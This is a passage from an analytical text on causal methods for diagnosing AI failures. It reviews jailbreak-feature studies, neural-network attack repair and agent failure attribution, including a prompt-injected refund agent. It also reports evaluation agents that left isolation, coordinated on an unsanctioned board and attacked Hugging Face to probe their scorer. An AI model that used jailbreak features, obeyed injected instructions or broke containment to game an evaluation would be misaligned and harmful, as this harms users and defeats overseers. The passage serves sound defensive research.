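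For the same reason, the 35,000 attempts provide less evidence than 35,000 independent records would. A template feature, such as length, has the same value in all 350 attempts that use that template. At the 5 per cent level used for PC, a correlation of about 0.01 is significant with 35,000 independent records, but it would have to be about 0.2 with 100 independent records, one for each template. Causal Analyst doesn't use this test, but it learns from the same repeated rows.

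Pan and colleagues set aside 5,000 attempts for testing and balanced the training and test sets by type of answer, not by template. Because templates repeat, a model could do well on the test set by recognising ones it had already seen. Holding out whole templates would be a fairer test.

### What shuffling tests

To show that their graph reflects real causes, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that prompt features no longer matched the models' responses, then learned the graph again. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score for predicting the type of answer fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

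This shows that prompts and answers were associated in the original data, but not that the associations were causal. In the earlier example of a detector whose alarm nobody acts on, the alarm predicted abnormal output without affecting it, and shuffling the alarm log would have destroyed that association too.

The result also gives some reason for caution about the remaining arrows. The original graph has 213 arrows and the graph learned from the shuffled data has 78. They differ by exactly 135 arrows, so all 78 were also in the original graph. If the shuffling left the relationships between prompt features intact, many of the 78 may reflect those relationships. Otherwise, more than a third of the original graph could be an artefact of the method or its constraints. The paper describes an F1 score of 0.66 as close to random guessing, so a score of 0.81 is less impressive than it first appears.

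### The same suspects for different answers

The researchers list the same five leading direct causes for harmful answers and warnings: encryption, an admirable character, a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. Four of these are also among the five listed for refusals.

Some overlap is reasonable, because one answer can contain both harmful material and a warning. A feature could also cause both outcomes by making harmful answers more common and refusals rarer. But the lists don't give the direction of any effect, and the researchers chose the entries by how often they occurred together with the answer, which measures association. An investigator would get nearly the same suspected causes for a harmful answer as for a refusal.

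The paper also describes the graph inconsistently. In the text, the scrambled-characters feature is a direct cause of harmful answers, but it is listed under guidance instead of harmful answers.

### Rewriting prompts as an intervention

The paper's best causal evidence comes from changing prompts. Pan and colleagues trained a model to strengthen features that the graph identified as causes, applied it to unsuccessful prompts, and measured how often four of the language models then gave harmful answers. The rate rose by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points on the researchers' own prompts and by 0.2 to 15.8 points on two public sets of prompts.

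The smallest increases may be due to chance. If the 5,000 held-out attempts were spread evenly over the seven models, an increase of 0.7 points would be about five prompts. The larger increases are less likely to be due to chance. Greater prompt length doesn't explain the increase on Qwen, one of the four models. The rate there rose from 23.7 to 28.0 per cent after rewriting, but only to 23.8 or 24.7 per cent when the researchers padded the prompts to about the same length with meaningless text.

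Rewriting the prompts had an effect, but the experiment can't show that the intended feature caused it, because rewriting a sentence usually changes several features at once. In the paper's example, the text added to increase the number of task steps also constrains the form of the answer, which is a separate feature in the data set.

The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the same rewriting model strengthens features that the graph does not identify as causes. If those changes worked equally well, the graph would have contributed nothing. A better experiment would add or remove one feature at random and have independent readers check that the other features stayed the same.

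The paper's defensive tool, which extracts the real request from a disguised prompt, has a similar problem. Its output overlapped more with the correct wording when it was trained with the graph than without it (21.7 against 16.2 on a scale of 100). The tool cut the success rate of rewritten attacks to 5 per cent on the researchers' own prompts. But they didn't test the version without the graph against those attacks, so the result supports extracting the request but gives little evidence that the graph helps.

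The seven models date from August 2023 to October 2024, and the study covers only attacks built from templates, so its success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Repeating the study on newer models would not fix the problems with repeated templates and bundled features.

### Explaining one harmful answer

Causal Analyst also explains individual answers. It gives GPT-4o the prompt, the type of answer and ten chains of arrows from the graph, with an instruction to identify which details of the prompt led to the answer. It does not check whether the answer would have been different without those details.

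The published code also selects chains in a questionable way. It draws them at random, with probabilities proportional to the sum of the weights on their arrows, but in a linear model the effect along a chain is the product of its weights. For example, a chain of three arrows with weights of 0.5 each passes on an eighth of a change and a single arrow of 0.5 passes on half, but the code is three times as likely to draw the longer chain.

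An investigator with access to the model can test an explanation by removing one detail from the original prompt and running both versions many times. If the model gives a harmful answer in 60 per cent of runs with the detail and 15 per cent without it, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 0.75, that the detail was necessary for the harmful answer. The test requires no graph, although a graph might suggest which details to remove first.

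### A Bayesian network over hidden features

The input alone may not explain why a model went wrong. Inside a neural network, each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. There are far too many to give each one a node with a conditional probability table. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, build a much smaller Bayesian network in five steps:

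1. They run training inputs through the neural network and record the neurons' values at selected layers.
2. They compress each layer's values into a few numbers, called hidden features. One of their techniques, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the values vary most.
3. They divide the range of each feature into intervals. They can also add an interval at each end for values outside the range seen in training.
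4. They make each feature a node and draw an arrow from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next.
5. They fill in the tables by counting how often each interval occurs for each combination of intervals in the previous layer.

One example uses six yes-or-no nodes to represent three layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The first of those layers alone produces 5,408 numbers. The number of nodes has to be small because each node has every feature in the previous layer as a parent, so its probability table would soon become unmanageable if more were added.

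The Bayesian network can use a feature of the input to estimate which label the classifier will probably give, or use the label to estimate which features were probably present earlier. Berthier and colleagues also propose two ways to monitor a classifier in use. An engineer can rebuild the network's probability tables from recent inputs and compare them with the originals, which may reveal that the classifier now works in a different environment. The engineer can also flag any input to which the network gives a probability of zero.

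The second rule guarantees that no input used to fill in the tables sets off an alarm. But a harmless new input can easily produce a combination that never occurred in training, especially when the tables are large. An attack may also go unnoticed if it changes the neurons only in directions that the compression discards. Even a correct alarm wouldn't identify the cause, because this network, like the one learned from normal traffic records, has no node for an attack or a fault.

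### Whether the arrows between layers are causal

A neural network is a structural causal model, because each neuron's value is a function of the values before it. An engineer can set a neuron to any value and compute the exact effect. A Bayesian network loses this exactness when it replaces thousands of neurons with a handful of features.

Suppose a layer has two features that are each high half the time and agree on 90 per cent of inputs. The Bayesian network includes only the first, but a feature in the next layer copies the second. The estimated probability that the later feature is high is 0.9 when the first feature is high and 0.1 when it is low. The arrow from the first feature to the later one therefore looks strong, even though changing only the first would have no effect on the later one. The omitted second feature is a hidden common cause of the kind that misleads structure learning.

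Berthier and colleagues call the forward queries "causal reasoning", but they assume the arrows follow the order of the layers and estimate the probabilities from observations. That order matches the direction of the calculation, which rules out some mistakes, but the probabilities only summarise dependence unless someone checks them by changing the neurons.

The experiments use the network to generate test images for two small digit classifiers, and don't test it as a diagnostic tool. The program picks an interval that few test images have reached and searches for a small change that would move an existing image into it. Some of the changed images received a different label, which makes them adversarial examples, and most of these came from runs that included the intervals beyond the range of the training data. This suggests that unusual feature values can help find a classifier's weak points.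 It doesn't show how many real attacks would produce such values, because the program deliberately searched for them.

### Comparing clean and attacked calculations

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) record which individual neurons become active for each input, their values and the weights that connect them. They call the result an inference provenance graph, by analogy with the graphs that security analysts build from a computer's logs to trace an intrusion.

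DeepProv then compares graphs from clean inputs with graphs from adversarial examples. It measures how often each neuron is active and how high its values are. It also trains a second neural network to tell the two kinds of graph apart, and this network was 99 per cent accurate. DeepProv then uses feature attribution to find the neurons and connections that most influenced the second network's classifications.

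The comparison produces a list of possible repairs. If a neuron is active only under attack, DeepProv sets it to zero. For other suspicious neurons, it moves the value towards one that is typical of clean inputs. The model's weights stay the same. DeepProv scores each repair by

score = change in accuracy on clean inputs + average change in accuracy under attack

and discards any repair whose score isn't positive. It then tries the remaining repairs in combination and keeps those that raise the total.

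Ben Hmida and colleagues tested the system on image classifiers and malware detectors. The table shows accuracy before and after repair, under the same attack used to design the repair. FGSM changes all pixels in a single step calculated from the model's gradient, and Square tries random square-shaped changes. The attacks on malware detectors add features to a malicious program until the detector classifies it as harmless.

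| Classifier | Attack | Under attack, before | Under attack, after | Clean inputs, before | Clean inputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | FGSM | 5.9% | 73.1% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Square | 38.4% | 58.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Small colour images (ResNet18) | FGSM | 11.1% | 64.7% | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| Small colour images (ResNet18) | Square | 4.1% | 37.6% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
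| Malware, by behaviour | Added features | 52.6% | 87.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Malware, by file contents | Added features | 0.05% | 84.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% |

These improvements are large, but the ResNet18 results depend on a separate detector as well as the repairs. Repairs had less effect on this larger network, so the researchers added the detector to apply them only to inputs it classifies as adversarial. In the paper's table, the loss on clean images is between 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1 to 2 per cent reported in the text.

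Repairs designed for one attack sometimes helped against another. On the digit classifier, repairs for FGSM worked almost as well against PGD, which applies similar changes in several steps. But repairs for the SPSA attack reduced accuracy against another attack, APGD-DLR, from 40.6 to 25.2 per cent, so an engineer who misidentified the attack could make the model worse. The reported tests don't include an attacker who knows about the repairs and adapts to them.

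### Repairing a symptom

DeepProv's graph has a better causal basis than the Bayesian network over hidden features, because its arrows are the connections through which the model computes its answer. However, its comparison of clean and attacked inputs only reveals associations. A neuron that behaves differently under attack may have no influence on the wrong label. The attributions don't settle whether it does, since they explain how the second network recognised the attack. The industrial anomaly detectors have the same limitation, because explaining their alarms doesn't explain the monitored system.

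The repairs provide the causal evidence because changing a neuron's value is an intervention. The resulting change in accuracy shows that the altered neurons, as a group, affect the model's answers under attack.

But a repair can work without identifying where the problem began. In the digit classifier, the first "layer" is the image's 784 pixels. Repairing that layer alone raised accuracy under FGSM to 63.7 per cent, which was most of the improvement gained by repairing all layers (73.1 per cent). Pixels near the edge are almost always black in clean images, so setting to zero those that are active only under attack probably just erases the attacker's noise. This is a sensible defence, but it doesn't reveal a fault inside the model.

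The experiments also compare attacked inputs only with clean ones. An investigator may have to distinguish an attack from a damaged camera or a faulty update, which could also produce unusual neuron values. Testing whether DeepProv's graphs separate such faults from attacks would require examples of the faults.

Neither DeepProv nor the Bayesian network over hidden features has results for language models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal methods for language-model security, presents a framework that traces influence on a language model's safety-related decisions from layer to layer. The survey reports detection rates above 95 per cent for jailbreaks, false statements, hidden backdoors and unfair outputs. With a detector that accurate, an investigator could identify a prompt as a probable jailbreak. To find out which part of the model produced the harmful answer, the investigator would still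 have to change the suspected part and see whether the answer changed.

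## Which step caused an AI agent to fail

An AI agent calls a language model many times in one run, and later calls depend on the output of earlier ones. An investigator must therefore find where the run went wrong as well as why the model answered as it did.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an injected instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund command caused the harm, but it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier, after reading the message.

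### A run as a graph

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent receives an observation, retrieves material from memory, reasons, plans and acts. A tool returns a result, which goes into memory and influences the next step. A diagram with one node per component contains a cycle, because memory affects actions and actions affect memory. Giving every step its own copy of each node removes the cycle. Memory at step 3 affects the action at step 3, which affects memory at step 4, so all arrows run forward in time.

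Shah's version has three kinds of variable for each step k. The state sₖ is everything the model sees when it chooses: its instructions, retrieved text, earlier messages and tool results. The action is aₖ, and oₖ is the result that the tool returns. The probability of a run then factorises like that of any Bayesian network:

P(run) = ∏ₖ P(aₖ | sₖ) × P(oₖ | aₖ, earlier steps)

Nobody could fill in a conditional probability table for aₖ, because its parents include the whole text so far, and a long text almost never occurs twice. But an investigator who still has the model doesn't need the table, because running the model again on the same text gives another sample from the same distribution.

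The full graph barely narrows the search, because the model can use anything in its input and so nearly every step has an arrow to every later step. These arrows show which information was available, but the investigator still has to find out which of it made a difference.

### Whether there is one decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. The correction leaves earlier steps unchanged, while later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

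A failure may have more than one decisive mistake, or none. If two mistakes were both necessary for the failure, both are decisive, and choosing the earlier one is only a convention. If each mistake was enough by itself, neither is decisive, just as neither of two sufficient web pages passes the but-for test.

Taken literally, the clause about later steps can also make a harmless mistake the decisive error. Suppose an agent misspells a name at step 2, with no consequences, and misreads a table at step 9. Under the definition, correcting step 2 also makes every later step correct, including step 9, so the run succeeds and the misspelling counts as decisive. The people who labelled the data evidently used more judgment than this, since they had to pick out the most severe mistakes.

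Other researchers define the step differently. When no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the one that reduces it most. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) looks for the point when the failure became inevitable, which emphasises the last chance to recover.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a team of agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions. The coordinating agent passed them on without checking them at step 9, and a third agent invented a solution from them at step 12. The earliest mistake was at step 8, but Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as decisive. An engineer might reasonably fix all three. Asking for a single decisive step makes sense only after stating what the answer will be used for.

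### Reading the log

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When data set to test whether language models can find the responsible agent and the decisive step. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and experts built the other by hand. Runs of the generated systems have at most 10 steps, while those of the hand-built system have up to 130.

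Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but the experts worked from the logs and the websites the agents had visited. The labels are therefore careful judgments, so a method that disagrees with one isn't always wrong.

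The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log: giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it identified a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct solution to the agents' task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
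|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

Later papers often quote two averages from this study, 53.5 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps. The first comes from reading everything at once and the second from reading step by step. Both averages include tests without the correct solution and give the two kinds of system equal weight.

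Exact accuracy understates how useful these methods can be. On the hand-built system, reading everything at once came within five steps of the labelled step in 43 per cent of cases. All three methods also correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but someone investigating a single incident needs more.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these percentages for models that simply read the log and answered:

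| Model | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 57.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 39.3 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 generated and 28 hand-built failures, about half the data set. With 28 failures, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column amounts to one case. But the improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be due to sampling chance, and the claim that models find the right step only 14 per cent of the time is out of date.

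Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small models. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of generated failures, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14 per cent. They conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers show. That may be right, but the classifiers learned from labelled failures and the prompted models did not, so some of the advantage could come from learning where the experts usually place a mistake.

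### Causal graphs inferred from the log

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on plain reading by using a causal graph. To find the responsible agent, Ma and colleagues draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that took its output as input, then reverse all the arrows. They score each agent by multiplying its Shapley value, with the agents as the players, by the improvement they would expect if that agent had performed normally.

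One method for finding the step describes each step by features such as its complexity and the consistency of its text. It then infers a causal graph using independence tests, much as the PC algorithm does, while holding fixed a summary of the task and the system's settings. Linear regressions estimate the effect along each path to the failure. The proof that the method recovers the true graph assumes that the summary captures every hidden common cause, which nobody can check from the logs.

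The reversed arrows are hard to defend as causal. In the researchers' example, one agent collects incomplete data and a second agent's analysis fails as a result. Reversing the arrow would make the failed analysis a cause of the poor data. Following arrows from a symptom back to its source can still be a good way to search, and the reversal does help prediction. Without it, accuracy on steps in the generated systems fell from 36.2 to 28.1 per cent.

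The full method found the right step in 36.2 per cent of the generated systems' failures and 18.2 per cent of the hand-built system's. Ma and colleagues compare this with 25.5 and 7.0 per cent for step-by-step reading. Zhang and colleagues published the same two figures for GPT-4o, but Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing. If their own results come from that tenth, they cover only about six of the hand-built system's failures.

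A repair test provides better evidence. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o revise the suspected step using the diagnosis, and ran the agents again from there. The success rate was 37.8 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent after random changes and 15.4 per cent without repair. This shows that the diagnoses were useful. The test did not include repairs based on an ordinary reading of the log, so it does not show whether the causal graph made the diagnoses useful.

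### A graph drawn by a language model

DCFA, the method of Wang and colleagues, has a language model do the causal reasoning. The model first lists minor errors in the log. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

Requiring a cause to be both necessary and sufficient leaves out many real causes. The refund agent could not have issued the refund without both an order number and the injected instruction. Neither was enough alone, so on a strict reading neither gets an arrow to the refund.

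In the second stage, a model writes a corrected version of the whole run. The program takes the corrected steps up to step i, adds the original steps after i, and has a model predict the final answer. The score for step i is the increase in similarity to the correct answer:

ΔS(i) = S(first i steps corrected) − S(first i − 1 steps corrected)

The program follows the arrows forward and backward from the proposed error, looking for steps with positive scores, and then makes a final choice.

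These spliced runs can be incoherent, because the later steps were responding to mistakes that have since been corrected. If the refund agent's decision is corrected to a refusal but the log still continues with the refund command, the outcome is still a refund. The outcome improves only when the command itself is corrected. If the predicting model predicts from the spliced log as written, the score will tend to favour late steps that carried out an earlier mistake.

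DCFA found the correct step in an average of 44.8 per cent of failures in the generated systems and 20.7 per cent in the hand-built one, across six language models. The strongest earlier method averaged 32.3 and 16.7 per cent. DCFA's second stage added 2.7 percentage points on average, but raised the running time from 32 to 300 seconds and the tokens (pieces of text) processed from 13,000 to 32,000. DCFA's best result on the hand-built system was 24.1 per cent, with GPT-5. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored higher with a plain prompt, though on a different set of failures.

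DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task. Developers usually have that answer when testing an agent, but a user whose agent has just failed may not.

### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay replaces predictions with new runs. Its basic procedure is:

1. Record the exact input and output of every step.
2. Choose a step and keep all earlier steps as they were.
3. Have the same model make that step's choice again from the same input.
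4. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Do the same for every other step.

Only the randomness in the model's choice changes at this step. If the bad outcome becomes less common, the run could still have gone differently at that point.

The difficulty is that every later step is also resampled. Suppose the refund agent obeys the injected instruction 60 per cent of the time, looks up the order in almost the same way each time, and always carries out its decision.

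| Step redrawn | Chance of a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Decide | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

Redrawing the order lookup also gives the agent another chance to decide, which is the only reason the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah's point-of-commitment rule addresses this by choosing the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. It correctly picks the decision, after which no redrawing would have rescued the run.

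The rule finds the last step at which the agent could have avoided the failure, which may not be where the failure began. Its answer can also change with the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of noticing its mistake and cancelling the refund before it writes the confirmation. If two of 20 reruns avoid the failure this way, the interval still includes zero and the rule selects the decision. If ten of 100 do, the interval excludes zero and the rule selects the cancellation step.

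Redrawing can also miss an attack that nearly always succeeds. If the agent obeys the injected instruction 99 per cent of the time, redrawing its decision hardly ever changes the outcome. If only one rerun in 100 avoided the failure, no step would count as responsible under the rule.

To test the attack, the investigator has to change the message. Causal Agent Replay allows this, and it can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from a given step onward. If refunds occur in 99 per cent of reruns with the injected instruction and 2 per cent without it, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least 0.98 that the instruction was necessary for the refund.

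### When two steps fail together

Causal Agent Replay uses Shapley values for failures that need more than one bad step. It keeps some steps as recorded, resamples the others, and measures how often the outcome is bad. A step's share of the blame is how much more often, on average, the outcome is bad when that step is kept as recorded rather than resampled.

Shah tested this on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Its published total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. Failure then has a probability of 0.09 with both steps redrawn, 0.3 with one kept, and 1 with both kept. Each step's share is

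½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.7 for the same two steps, which counts some of the responsibility twice.

These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Shah tested it only on artificial systems with known causes, and doesn't report its accuracy on Who&When or how much computation it needs. The number of model calls grows quickly with the number of steps. In a 50-step run, redrawing each step and all the steps after it 20 times takes 20 × (50 × 51 / 2), or 25,500 calls, before calculating any Shapley values. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools, so reruns could not make real payments to customers.

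### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better choice at one step would have made a failed run succeed. A language model writes three slightly edited versions of the step. If at least one of them leads to success, the step counts as causally responsible.

The researchers tried this on 1,299 failures in mathematics, programming, web search and medical questions, and report repairing 555, or 42.7 per cent. They confirmed 201 of these repairs, all in programming, by running the changed code against its tests. For the other 354, a language model predicted that the repair would work. People who checked samples of the model's predictions agreed with 20 of 22 in web search and 25 of 29 in medical questions, excluding unclear cases. The paper's programming figures are also inconsistent, since it lists 523 successes and 488 failures,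 a total of 1,011, among only 947 tasks.

The model that writes the repairs also sees the correct answer, but is told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of proposed repairs fell by 21 points in web search and 6 points in medical questions. Some repairs may therefore have supplied missing information at a convenient step instead of correcting a mistake there.

Suspecting a step because one of three reruns succeeds after it is edited also produces false positives when the agent's later steps vary by chance. If an unchanged rerun succeeds 20 per cent of the time, an edit that makes no difference has a 49 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts. The investigator would have to rerun the unedited step just as often and compare the success rates.

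CausalFlow is cheap to run. The four main experiments cost about $85 in total, including the original runs, and the average cost per repair ranged from 5 cents for programming to 51 cents for web search. For programming, a simpler method that rewrote the whole answer repaired 80 per cent of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41 per cent, so a developer who only wants working code may not need to know which step failed.

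### The case for executed counterfactuals

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that one cannot tell from reading a log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of multi-agent failures in which one supposed cause, poor verification, was also frequent in successful runs.

A log of successful attacks can make one route look especially dangerous simply because most attacks used it. In one analysis of a collection of attacks on agents, responses from outside services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 per cent of the labelled test tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio for success was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between this route and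 others.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of its history should be tested. The investigator restores the agent's situation at some point in the run, changes only the suspected part of the history, and lets the agent continue. For example, the investigator can keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source. In an experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own earlier reasoning. This kind of test could also show whether an agent obeys an injected instruction because of its wording or because of where it appears.

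They also show that a restored situation may behave differently from the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies lacked the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched the original. An investigator should therefore first rerun the agent with nothing changed and compare the rerun with the original. The final scores never differed in this test, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem.

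That experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors change an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that several methods already run real interventions, including Causal Agent Replay, and CausalFlow when it can execute code. But they found no report of how faithfully any of these methods' reruns reproduce the original run.

### When nobody can rerun the agent

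Investigators often can't meet this standard. The company may have retired the model, the attacker may have taken down the web page, or a rerun might send real emails. Reruns may also require thousands of new model calls, which would use far more tokens than reading the log. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reading a long log all at once took about 17,000 tokens.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept a method that predicts causes from logs if it has been validated on a representative set of failures whose causes were confirmed by reruns. Who&When is unsuitable for this validation because its labels come from human judgment. They describe a successor, Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 labels were made by replaying runs exactly up to a certain step and then inserting one known error. A method validated on Who&When Pro might still do worse on natural failures, or on attacks designed to look like ordinary mistakes.

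Logs can also contain natural experiments. If an agent received exactly the same input many times and made different choices by chance, comparing the outcomes shows the effect of the choice, because hidden factors can only have influenced the choice through the recorded input. This works for the first steps of a standard task, but later inputs rarely repeat.

A sensible compromise is to have a model read the log and flag likely steps, then rerun only those. Testing five steps near the middle of a 50-step run, with 20 reruns each, takes roughly 2,500 calls instead of the 25,500 needed to test every step. The model may miss the step that caused the failure, so the investigator should also test a few steps it did not flag.

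### Bayesian networks or only causal graphs

None of these four methods uses a Bayesian network to calculate the posterior probability of each possible cause.

| Method | Graph | Where the counterfactual comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Learned from logged features, with reversed arrows between agents | Simulation, with reruns only in the repair test |
| Wang and colleagues (DCFA) | Drawn by a language model, without probabilities | A language model's prediction |
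| Shah (Causal Agent Replay) | The order of the steps | New runs |
| Bonagiri and colleagues (CausalFlow) | A chain of steps | Executed code for programming, predictions elsewhere |

Causal Agent Replay comes closest to a causal Bayesian network, because it treats an agent's run as a structural causal model and samples from its conditional distributions. But it starts from a known failure and measures what would change that outcome. It doesn't compare how likely an injected instruction and a faulty update are as causes when the evidence for both is uncertain.

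Rerunning the agent with each combination of the two causes could fill in the conditional probability table of a Bayesian network that includes both, but the prior probabilities would have to come from another source.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

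METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents did, how they reasoned and what they shared, not from a counterfactual test, which would require new runs with the suspected motive removed. Written reasoning is good evidence of what an agent was considering, but it may leave out something that influenced the choice.

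An experiment could test the inference by running the agents in a closed copy of the evaluation with a simulated target. If telling the agents at the start exactly how the scorer works made far fewer of them attack, that would support METR's explanation. Giving them the answers instead would test the rival explanation.

The message board needs a separate test. A few early messages could have influenced hundreds of the 700 agents, so their decisions may not have been independent. In the graph of the incident, those messages would be common causes of many agents' actions. Removing the board from some runs would show how many agents attack without it, and removing individual messages would show whether any of them was decisive. Each test would need to rerun the whole group many times, because rerunning one agent while replaying the other 1,199 agents' recorded messages would hide any effect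 it had on them.

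## How an adversary can mislead the causal analysis

The probabilities in a Bayesian network describe how often causes occurred, and what traces they left, when someone collected the data or questioned the experts. Worn cables will keep failing in much the same way after engineers start using the network, but an attacker who learns how investigators reason can change tactics. If investigators stop looking for attacks whenever they find a faulty update, attackers gain by waiting for a faulty update before they strike. Once attackers do this, a faulty update is no longer a good reason to stop looking, even if it was at first.

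Besides choosing when to attack, an adversary can forge evidence, corrupt the data investigators use to learn the Bayesian network, or change how the attacked system works.

### Attacks timed to coincide with faults

In the assistant example, confirming that the update was faulty lowered the probability of an injected instruction from 0.28 to 0.02. That calculation assumed that attacks are no more common during faulty updates than at other times. But outsiders can often tell when a product is malfunctioning, as users of Claude Code did.

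Suppose attackers take advantage of this, so that the probability of an injected instruction is 0.10 during a faulty update and still 0.01 otherwise. Given abnormal output and a confirmed faulty update, the probability of an attack is

(0.10 × 0.8801) / (0.10 × 0.8801 + 0.90 × 0.4006) ≈ 0.20

The probability of an attack was 0.39 before anyone examined the update, and confirming the fault still lowers it. This would cease to be true only if attackers struck during about 79 per cent of faulty updates. But an investigator who closes the case after finding the fault now misses an attack one time in five rather than one time in fifty.

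The timing also confounds estimates of necessity. Attacked sessions now fail more often partly because more of them run on a faulty update. If an analyst compares all attacked sessions with all others, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of 0.98 that the attack was necessary for an attacked session's failure. Applying the formula separately to sessions with and without a faulty update gives the correct figure, 0.83.

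Adding an arrow from the faulty update to the injected instruction fixes this and requires only one more number in the tables. Estimating it takes recent records, because older ones predate the change in attackers' behaviour. With reliable labels, a change this large would soon be obvious, because among 500 sessions with a faulty update we would expect 5 injected instructions at the old rate and 50 at the new rate.

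### Forged signs and false flags

Suppose a certain error message appears in 90 per cent of faults and 10 per cent of attacks. Seeing it favours a fault by nine to one. Now suppose attackers manage to write the message into the log in 80 per cent of attacks. It then appears in all of those attacks and in a tenth of the rest:

P(message | attack) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.1, so the message provides almost no evidence. If a floodgate sensor has a 0.24 prior probability of attack, the message should lower that probability only to 0.22, but an operator who ignores the possibility of forgery would lower it to 0.03.

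Forgery also weakens the evidence from a missing message, which now favours an attack by only 1.8 to one, down from nine to one. Even if attackers succeed in forging the message in only 10 per cent of attacks, its presence favours a fault by 4.7 to one, about half the original ratio.

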